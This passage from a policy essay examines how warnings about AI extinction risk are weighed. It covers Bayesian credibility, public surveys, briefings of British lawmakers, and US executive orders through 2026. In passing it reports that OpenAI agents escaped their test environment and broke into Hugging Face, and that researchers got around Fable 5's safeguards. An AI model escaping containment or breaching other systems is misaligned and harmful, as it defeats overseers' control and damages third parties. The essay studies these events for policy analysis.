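The other three charges concern the effects of the warnings, and two of them depend on whether the danger is real. Talking about extinction is hardly a distraction if it is a serious possibility, and if it isn't, the people Landau-Taylor blames for speeding up AI have only brought forward a useful technology. The charge of inciting violence doesn't depend on whether the danger is real, because a true warning can drive someone to violence as easily as a false one.

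Arguments about AI itself are more useful to an official deciding whether to believe the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues examine one they call "checkpoints for intervention". According to this argument, before an AI could destroy humanity, people would have to build a superintelligence, let it run an automated economy or give it access to terrible weapons, and then fail to switch it off. They could stop at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, advises against building a doomsday computer at all.

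Swoboda and colleagues reply that the later checkpoints may fail, because a system that far exceeds human abilities could manipulate people or obtain resources without their help. The remaining checkpoint is the decision whether to build such a system, and Pinker and Yudkowsky give the same advice about that.

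## What makes a warning believable

Most officials can't check an argument about superintelligence themselves, so they have to decide how much weight to give other people's warnings. According to probability theory, a warning is strong evidence when people would be much more likely to give it if the danger were real than if it weren't.

### How far one warning should move a listener

To apply the rule, divide the chance that someone would give the warning if the danger is real by the chance that they would give it anyway. The result is the likelihood ratio. Then write the listener's starting belief as odds and multiply:

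odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a danger is real, which means odds of 1 to 19. The listener also thinks the chief executive of an AI company would be 80 percent likely to warn about a real danger and 50 percent likely to warn without one, because alarm can also attract investors. A warning is then 1.6 times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing one raises the odds to 1.6 to 19, or about 8 percent.

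Now suppose a safety researcher resigns over the danger and gives up valuable shares. The listener guesses that 10 percent of researchers would do this if the danger were real and 2 percent would if it weren't. The resignation is therefore five times as likely if the danger is real, and it should raise the listener's belief from 5 to 21 percent. Such a resignation is a costly signal, meaning an act that is expensive for someone who doesn't believe what they say. The expense makes the warning better evidence because it deters people who don't mean it.

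A more suspicious listener may think the researcher is part of a lobbying campaign. That suspicion alone would make the resignation equally likely whether or not there is a danger, which gives a ratio of 1 and leaves the listener's belief at 5 percent. But this listener also reasons that campaigners with real evidence would publish it, while those without any would need a dramatic gesture. This makes the resignation slightly more likely if there is no danger, so the listener's belief in the danger falls below 5 percent.

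| Warning | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Ratio | Belief afterward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive speaks out | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 8% |
| Resignation, seen as sincere | 10% | 2% | 5 | 21% |
| Resignation, seen as a ploy | 8% | 10% | 0.8 | 4% |

The trusting and suspicious listeners started with the same belief, saw the same event and applied the same rule, but the trusting one now thinks the danger is five times as likely as the suspicious one does. After three such resignations, each independent of the others, the trusting listener would put the probability of danger at 87 percent and the suspicious one would put it below 3 percent. More warnings can therefore polarize people who reason correctly, if they disagree about source credibility, meaning how competent and honest they think the speaker is.

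Many listeners will be unsure whether a resignation like Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic in September 2026 is sincere. Someone who thinks a researcher is equally likely to be sincere or scheming should expect a resignation 9 percent of the time if the danger is real and 6 percent of the time if it isn't. Because a resignation is only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, this listener's belief in the danger rises to just 7 percent, much closer to the suspicious listener's 4 percent than to the trusting listener's 21. Critics can therefore cancel most of the credibility a speaker gains from making a sacrifice by raising reasonable doubt about the speaker's sincerity, without having to prove dishonesty.

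### Witnesses who copy one another

If a second researcher resigns for separate reasons, the trusting listener's belief should rise from 21 to 57 percent. But the second researcher may have been following the first. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of imitation, whether or not the danger is real. The chance of a second resignation is then 19 percent if the danger is real and about 12 percent if it isn't. The ratio of these chances falls from 5 to 1.6, so the listener's belief should rise only to 30 percent. If the chance of imitation is 50 percent, the second resignation should raise the belief by only about one percentage point.

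Independent resignations are so rare that when two happen close together, imitation is a good explanation for the second. Even a small chance of copying therefore makes the second resignation much weaker evidence.

Officials have good reason to ask what each witness has seen firsthand. A second researcher who reports a different failed test adds more evidence than one who was persuaded by the first researcher.

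### Trust in AI scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares how Americans see AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. In surveys of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's national panel, 1,716 adults answered questions about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2025, and 1,538 answered questions about climate scientists in November 2023. Respondents rated each group on 13 statements, on a scale from 1 to 5.

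| Rating | AI scientists | Climate scientists | Scientists in general |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Liberal lead over conservatives, all 13 ratings | 0.28 | 1.32 | 0.85 |

Americans think AI scientists are nearly as competent as other scientists but much less trustworthy. This is a problem for scientists who warn about AI, because their credentials mainly show that they are competent. People are less inclined to trust a warning about AI than one about the climate, but conservatives and liberals distrust AI scientists almost equally. Ideology explains only 2 percent of the variation in opinions of AI scientists, compared with 31 percent for climate scientists.

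The AI figures predate the party gaps that opened in 2026, and the question was about AI scientists as a group, most of whom build or study AI without warning about its risks. AI scientists got their lowest score, 2.33, for avoiding unintended consequences. Someone who distrusts them for that reason already partly agrees with Bengio, and may be more willing to believe him than someone who trusts the whole profession.

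### Executives or an incident

In the summer of 2026 Engagious, a firm that runs focus groups, tested messages about AI risk on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which listeners turn a dial up or down to show which passages appeal to them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, the first on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August.

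The first script's argument was that participants should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Republicans think better of OpenAI than Democrats do, but someone can like a company's products and still think its chief executive has business reasons for sounding alarmed. Trump's allies had also been saying for some time that the companies wanted rules that would favor themselves. In the model's terms, conservatives may have put the ratio for an executive's warning close to 1.

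Between the two rounds, more details emerged about how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the three executives in the script with a plain account of the incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Both liberals and conservatives now found future catastrophes more plausible. They could accept that OpenAI's system had broken into another company without trusting Altman's judgment, because OpenAI had little reason to invent something so embarrassing.

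The comparison is suggestive at best. Engagious gives no sample sizes, and the script changed in other ways besides the incident. The second version also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. Any of these changes could have made the audience more receptive. Engagious was also trying to find a message that builds support for safety rules, so it wasn't a neutral judge of whether it had found one.

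Participants in the first round supported all six policies that Engagious described, including government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. This makes persuading people about catastrophe look less necessary. Conservatives preferred the specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

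### Extinction compared with other messages

People may accept that a danger is real and still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

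Jobs was the top theme, and children ranked near the top. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. One objection to the third reason is that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, changed public opinion even though hardly anyone watching had been through a nuclear attack. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World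 War. If they're right, the Hugging Face incident may have helped in the dial tests by giving people a first picture of what a loss of control looks like.

The message test didn't examine any of these explanations. Its ranking is also relative, so extinction could come sixth of six and still persuade many people. Three messages are a small sample of what people might say on a subject, and the mental health theme scored badly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist.

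A British experiment had a similar result with a better design. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI in March 2026, then measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so some of the willingness was genuine. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

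Jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. The American test didn't include environmental harm among its themes. People may also call a message about jobs compelling without thinking that politics can save their own jobs. In the American focus groups, participants often saw keeping a job or retraining as their own responsibility.

Describing a particular victim also seems to help. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. All the stories increased concern, but stories about a particular victim increased it more than stories that gave statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Extinction is hard to describe this way because it hasn't happened and the victims would be everyone.

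### When people hear the whole argument

It is hard to convince people of an argument with several steps in one sentence, but people who read or watch a longer case for extinction risk tend to become more worried. Campaigners against existential risk showed news articles and videos on the subject to 500 American and Dutch adults, in ten groups of 50. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 percent to 20.3 percent. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

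Those campaigners, however, had no comparison group and asked the same question twice, minutes apart, so some participants may have guessed which answer the campaigners wanted. The participants were also volunteers from a survey website whose users are unusually liberal and well educated. The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi had a control group and also made people take the danger slightly more seriously.

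Soares got a fuller hearing during an hour at Harvard in March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, answered a moderator's counterarguments for another 35, and then took audience questions. Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent. That overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose by only six points, from about 51 to 57 percent, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer before and after.

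| How much they had heard before | People | Average change in estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 points |

All the groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up. The pattern is roughly what the model predicts for people who reason well. Someone who already knows an argument has taken it into account and gets no new evidence from hearing it again, but the newcomers were hearing it for the first time. The newcomers also became more confident in their answers than any other group did, which is a little worrying after one evening with one speaker.

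There was no control group here either. Of the 129 people who filled in the first survey, 40 didn't fill in the second. If those who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early, the results would overstate how much it persuaded the audience. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just applauded, even in an anonymous poll.

Most lawmakers probably resemble the newcomers more than the experts. If so, a first briefing could change their minds considerably, but a fifth might have very little effect.

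### Getting a legislator's attention

Lawmakers have to notice a warning before they can believe it. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested what gets their attention. In late 2021 they worked with a think tank to send one of six emails, chosen at random, to each of more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and others described the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics. They then counted who clicked on the links and who signed up for or attended a webinar on AI.

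Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the plain description, and stories raised it by 34 percent. The researchers were surprised that the two were about equally effective, because people who work on AI policy emphasize technical expertise so much. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition, whatever their party. Offices in states that hadn't yet passed laws on AI engaged more, as did those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures most in need of information may therefore be the hardest to reach.

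These increases are relative, so if 3 in 100 offices had clicked on the plain email, a 34 percent increase would mean about 4 in 100. A click also doesn't show that a legislator's opinion changed. One story was about competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. None of the stories was about extinction, and many legislators would have found such a story bizarre in 2021.

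Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that narrative messages could weaken state legislators' support for childcare policies. A story that gets an email opened may therefore not be the best choice for a briefing meant to win support.

An experiment on other topics came closer to measuring real decisions. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Zelizer randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending bills. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he explains that he worked for a caucus in a Southern legislature and met about 75 of its members. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and gave each legislator four at random so he could compare how briefed and unbriefed legislators treated the same bill. The Niskanen Center also says that lawmakers take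 cues from their best-informed colleagues and follow them when those colleagues change their minds.

If AI works the same way, convincing one legislator whom others consult could matter more than convincing twenty whom nobody asks.

### Seventy briefings in Britain

The most detailed account of how politicians react to the extinction argument comes from a campaigner. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings that the group ControlAI held between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. The lawmakers belonged to several parties. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

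One in three of the lawmakers agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly, acknowledging the concern that AI could cause human extinction and calling for regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told ControlAI at the outset that lawmakers would never back such strong wording.

García Martínez thinks it mattered a great deal who made the claim. When a campaigner says that AI could wipe out humanity, a lawmaker asks how, and the campaigner has to make the whole case without any special authority. So García Martínez started with the one-sentence statement from 2023 and handed over the list of signatories. Lawmakers would read down the list, sometimes remarking that even Bill Gates had signed, and so they had a reason to listen before the explanation began.

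Some objected that chief executives were only hyping their products. García Martínez gave the usual reply, pointing to Hinton and to employees who had risked their shares. This is an argument from costly signals, and it also relies on the variety of the signatories, since a wish to sell AI can't explain why all of them signed. The list may therefore have persuaded people for better reasons than the fame of its signatories.

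Other objections had little to do with who was speaking. One staffer said that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" One lawmaker assumed that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Another Nobel laureate's signature would not have answered either objection. García Martínez advises asking questions until such a belief comes out and then challenging it gently, for instance by asking whether boards always prevent harm.

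About 80 to 85 percent of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, and hardly any had staff with time to study it. Several said that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. García Martínez also gave them reasons to believe the warnings and political reasons to act by bringing newspaper articles, which they often asked to keep, and polls showing that voters wanted regulation.

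The one-in-three figure should be read cautiously. ControlAI first approached lawmakers who were already interested in AI, and even those it contacted cold had chosen to accept a 45-minute meeting. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have signed after reading a short letter, or after a briefing about jobs and children. Supporting a campaign also commits a lawmaker to very little. Still, García Martínez is right to count public support and introductions to colleagues rather than polite remarks, which politicians make to almost everyone. Signing a statement about extinction carries some risk of ridicule, so it is itself a modest costly signal.

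*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that ControlAI has since won the support of more than a hundred British parliamentarians, while the extinction argument has done poorly with the public. The post concludes that the argument suits lawmakers but not voters. That may be true, since lawmakers get a long private meeting in which they can ask basic questions, and thinking about unlikely disasters is part of their job, whereas voters get a headline and have to find the time and motivation to act on it.

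But the tests of voters and the briefings of lawmakers measured different things, because only the voters had to choose between extinction and other harms. If Trippenbach and colleagues had briefed people on extinction for 45 minutes and then asked for a signature, a third might well have signed. And if ControlAI had offered lawmakers a choice of campaigns, most might have preferred the one about children.

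No published experiment seems to have given randomly chosen officials a warning about extinction from AI and then measured what they believed or how they voted. A group like ControlAI could run a small one at little cost, for example by starting half its briefings with the list of signatories and half with the Hugging Face incident. But 70 lawmakers are enough to detect only a large effect. With 35 in each half and about a third of them signing, the signing rates would have to differ by around 22 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Campaigners would learn much more from a test on several hundred state legislators, if they could get that many meetings.

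### The price of an extreme claim

Some people who warn about AI risk worry that the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares makes officials stop listening. What people say is also evidence of how careful they are, so we can use the same rule of probability to work out when this worry is justified.

Suppose a skeptical official thinks a visitor is equally likely to be a careful analyst or a habitual alarmist. The official expects 30 percent of careful analysts to put the risk at around 10 percent, and 1 percent of them to put it above 95. The official expects 10 percent of alarmists to give the lower estimate and 20 percent to give the higher one. If the visitor says 10 percent, the official's probability that the visitor is careful rises to 75 percent. If the visitor says 99 percent, it falls to about 5 percent, and the official will discount everything else the visitor says in the meeting.

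An official who already thought disaster likely would expect many careful people to give high estimates, and would think no worse of a visitor who gave one. An extreme estimate therefore damages a speaker's credibility most with the people who disagree most. That isn't a reason to give a lower one, because an official who learned that a visitor had said 10 percent for effect while privately believing 99 would have a much better reason for distrust. García Martínez likewise advises campaigners who believe that humanity could go extinct not to hide that belief.

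A little evidence suggests that experts prefer a sober source. Field tested four texts on AI researchers. They found an excerpt by Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, the most convincing. The others were an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that was mostly about other technologies, a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary news article. One respondent complained of getting "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". But the differences between the texts were small, and only 87 people got that far in the survey. Russell's advantage may also have come more from his reputation than from his tone.

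Strong claims can affect a speaker's political reputation as well as their reputation for accuracy. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* reports that when scientists speak about the risks of a controversial subject, people's impressions of the scientists' politics and credibility both change. Walter and colleagues found that AI scientists had little political reputation in early 2025, but a scientist who endorses a ban that only one party supports might acquire one.

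ControlAI's experience suggests that the word "extinction" alone doesn't put off every lawmaker. But the 2023 statement that García Martínez showed them gives no probability, and lawmakers who accept it may still balk at a visitor who is almost certain of disaster. The simplest test would be to give officials the same briefing with the probability of extinction put at either 10 or 95 percent, and ask them a month later whether they would invite the speaker back.

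## How the White House and federal agencies have received the warnings

A president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it the same way. This has let federal policy on AI risk change direction several times since 2023, mostly because the president was listening to different people. In 2026, some people also changed their minds because of a new AI model.

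### Biden's order and the AI Safety Institute

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that set out eight principles for AI. The first, according to the text on GovInfo, was that AI "must be safe and secure", which would require standardized evaluations. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require companies training the largest models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. The order covered models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out powerful cyberattacks, and models that could escape human control by deception. It added loss of control to federal policy alongside dangers that defense officials already took seriously.

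The Commerce Department then created the AI Safety Institute to develop tests and guidelines. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency known mainly for measurement.

A hostile Daily Beast article from March 2024 describes how well connected people warning about AI risk had become. RAND had helped shape the order, and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, had given her own p(doom) as 15 percent. NIST staff were reportedly close to mutiny because Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo wanted to fast-track Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, into a role at the institute. The article says Christiano put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 50 percent. His own 2023 estimates were 46 percent that humanity would irreversibly damage its future soon after building powerful AI, and 20 percent that most people would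 die. Raimondo made him the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024.

Testers who already expect a particular result are a reasonable concern. Publishing the methods and results so that skeptics can check them is a better safeguard than excluding everyone who takes the danger seriously. Exclusion would bias the tests in the other direction, and few people with no opinion on the subject know how to design them.

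A March 2024 report by Gladstone AI, a small company, compared the threat from AI to that of nuclear weapons and suggested possible jail time for unauthorized AI development. The State Department had commissioned the report for $250,000 but did not adopt its conclusions. According to The Daily Beast, the report's release also seemed to promote a new political committee that wanted strict AI laws by the end of the year. Biden's officials accepted the argument for testing and disclosure, but they never required a license to train a model or threatened anyone with prison.

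### Trump's first year

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Three days later he ordered his staff to write a plan for American leadership in AI.

Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach at a summit in Paris on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also made the regulatory capture argument, urging governments to ask who benefits when a large company requests safety rules. The White House's AI Action Plan later cited the speech in its introduction.

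In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But he kept the center's agreements with AI companies and much of its testing, and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

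The Action Plan followed in July. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes its aims as faster innovation, more infrastructure and leadership in international diplomacy and security. Trump signed three executive orders with it, on "woke AI" in government, permits for data centers and exports of American AI. Taken alone, these actions suggest that the warnings had no influence.

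The plan also called for research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on control of AI systems and on their resistance to attack. The Defense Department's research agency would lead this work. CAISI would evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks. The plan justified the research on the practical grounds that developers often can't explain why a model gives a particular answer, and the armed forces can't rely on something so unpredictable. By signing the introduction with two other officials, Sacks put his name to research that Russell or Bengio might have asked for. The concession was small, however, because a research program doesn't delay any company's next model.

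In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, a few months after the Senate had refused to block them. The Justice Department then joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Because that law concerns bias, AI ethics critics had as much reason to object as the people who warn about extinction. Trump was persuaded by the argument that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down.

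Sacks had treated GPT-5's disappointing release as proof that the people warning about AI risk were wrong. By January 2026, he was saying that the warnings themselves did harm, because too much pessimism could make the United States lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*).

### Mythos

Sacks left his post as AI adviser in March 2026 because as a temporary employee he could serve only 130 days, not because he had lost an argument over policy. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Sacks became co-chair of the president's science and technology council, whose members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

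In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic thought it too dangerous for general release and at first gave it to 12 American partners so they could repair their own systems. This was awkward for the administration because the Pentagon had recently labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

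On 17 April Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Amodei. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026) reports that they discussed the balance between innovation and safety. When reporters asked Trump about the meeting, he replied, "I have no idea." By the end of the month officials were drafting an action that would let them "save face and bring em back in", according to a source quoted in Axios's *Scoop* (2026).

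Vance was alarmed too. Sarkari Forms' *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a repost of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a call on which he told the heads of the largest AI companies that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. He had dismissed hand-wringing in Paris, so new personnel can't explain the change of tone. He had new evidence of a danger that was easy to picture, and he doesn't seem to have mentioned extinction.

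The White House also began deciding who could use Mythos, without any formal licensing system. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving the model to more companies. The White House did not examine OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as closely, although tests showed that model was almost as capable.

### The order that "doomers wanted"

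Officials spent weeks on an executive order that would have let companies submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went further and suggested approving models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, and Wiles publicly rebuked him for it. Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists wrote to the president asking him to have powerful models tested and approved.

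Trump called off the signing on 21 May, a few hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already on their way. He had spoken to Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg since the previous evening. According to Kahn, Sacks objected that the voluntary tests might work as licensing in practice and that a later administration could easily make them compulsory. Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and had reportedly said he wouldn't oppose it.

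*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who called the order unnecessary and "just something doomers wanted". The same source said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". A technology industry source raised objections unrelated to doomers, asking why the Treasury should take a leading part in fixing software flaws and whether companies could still show a model to allied governments during the 90 days. Semafor reports that the executives found allies on Hassett's staff and in Vance's office, so some of the people who helped to stop the order worked for the two officials who had sounded most worried.

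Twelve days later Trump signed a weaker version in private. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of this order of 2 June, works as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".
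3. Companies may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. Government and company together choose those partners, such as firms that run critical infrastructure, so that they can repair their systems first.

All of this is voluntary, and a separate clause bars reading that part of the order as permission for compulsory licensing. But Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct involvement in testing advanced models before release. The law firm expects that a company that stays out while its rivals take part may face informal pressure to join, which is close to what Sacks had feared.

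### Ninety minutes' notice

Ten days after that order ruled out licensing, the administration imposed something very similar on one company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this during a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to Bessent. The next day the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. Lutnick then banned Anthropic from providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national without government approval. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic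 couldn't check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

No American government had restricted the release of a leading AI model before. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that the same standard would stop every company from releasing new models. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thought the directive was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not written the export laws with publicly available AI in mind. Within a week, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and settle how to judge such flaws in future.

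Jassy was a more believable witness than most because he had no reputation as a doomer and was reporting a specific fault in a product his own company had a stake in. But he had also told Bessent that he was worried about every company's advanced models, and the administration acted only against Anthropic. Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already bad, and the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls since before Fable came out, partly because Anthropic had given Mythos to more foreign organizations than officials had approved. The episode shows that this administration will stop a model's release, but it's less clear that it would have done the same to a company it liked.

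### The answer to September

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after only four months there, and his warning got 142 million views on X within a day and a half, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Trump had to respond to a warning about extinction from people inside the industry just before an election.

The White House hosted AI executives on 29 September. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them. The companies agreed to a voluntary safety pact, which Trump called "tremendous self-policing".

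Trump also signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days, or until late November, to write a legal definition. The change creates a problem for campaigners, who use "superintelligence" for a kind of AI that they want governments to prohibit before anyone builds it. If the word comes to cover every chatbot, a call to ban superintelligence will sound absurd.

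In early October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, which includes Vance and Bessent. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence leads it. The force has 120 days, so its recommendations should be due around February 2027. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes a divided group. Bessent and Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry that rules would slow development or reduce competition. Even the sympathetic *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (Christoph, 2026) presents the task as reining in AI without giving up America's advantage.

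Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the force who used to work in Silicon Valley, told Curi that fixed rules would soon be out of date. He and other officials prefer outside audits that go directly to a company's board. Directors who know of a serious danger and hide it from investors can be sued under securities law, so an audit gives them a reason to act. This might work well for ordinary failures that cost shareholders money. It does much less about a catastrophe, which in the worst case would leave no one alive to sue, and where most of the harm falls on people who own no shares.

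Meanwhile the government's own AI testing center, CAISI, was in trouble. It had been renamed CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in three years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, says the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In April the Commerce Department hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor left after a few months. The center has also stopped publishing its findings, and in August Congress began asking why.

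According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration planned in October to have three of the center's senior officials report to the White House. Some people think this could bring the center more attention and money. Others fear that the White House will soften findings that embarrass the industry, whereas Raimondo's critics had feared that a worried tester would exaggerate the danger. Since the center no longer publishes, outsiders can't check either suspicion.

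By November the administration had not explained how it would check whether companies were keeping to the September pact. Its statement to the Associated Press promised continued American leadership and said that Trump had asked his science and technology council for a report on AI's risks. Sacks co-chairs the council and Zuckerberg is a member, so two of the three men who talked Trump out of signing in May will help write the report.

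### Do the same measures pass as national security?

A popular theory, with considerable evidence behind it, is that officials reject anything labeled "doomer" but accept the same measures when they are presented as national security. Lutnick dropped "safety" from the institute's name but kept tests for weapons risks. The Action Plan justified research on controlling AI by citing military needs. Trump signed an order for government testing, with the NSA in charge, less than two weeks after his allies dismissed such testing as something doomers wanted. The export controls on Anthropic, which were justified entirely on national security grounds, went further than any restriction Biden had placed on a model.

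Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Amodei asked for compulsory testing of advanced models on 10 June, eight days after Trump signed his order. The table compares Amodei's request with the order.

| | Amodei's request | Trump's order of 2 June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory? | Yes | No |
| Who tests | A qualified third party | The NSA and other agencies |
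| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | No |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | No |

The order overlaps with the warnings only on cyberattacks, where Mythos's abilities were already evident. It leaves out the dangers most closely linked to extinction.

The May draft also fits the theory poorly. It was already a cybersecurity measure for security agencies to carry out, yet opponents still called it a doomer project. The justification changed little between May and June, but the review period fell from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump seems to have accepted the measure because it became weaker, not because it was presented differently. Biden's order is another counterexample, since it used a defense law to collect test results and Trump still revoked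 it.

Mythos probably did more than any change of vocabulary to make the White House act on the warnings. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that it prompted White House officials to draft the order. They had heard for years that AI might help attackers, and they acted when a model could do it. The effect of Mythos is hard to separate from that of Sacks's departure, because the two happened within weeks of each other. But Sacks could still stop an order from outside the government in May, so his departure can't have mattered much.

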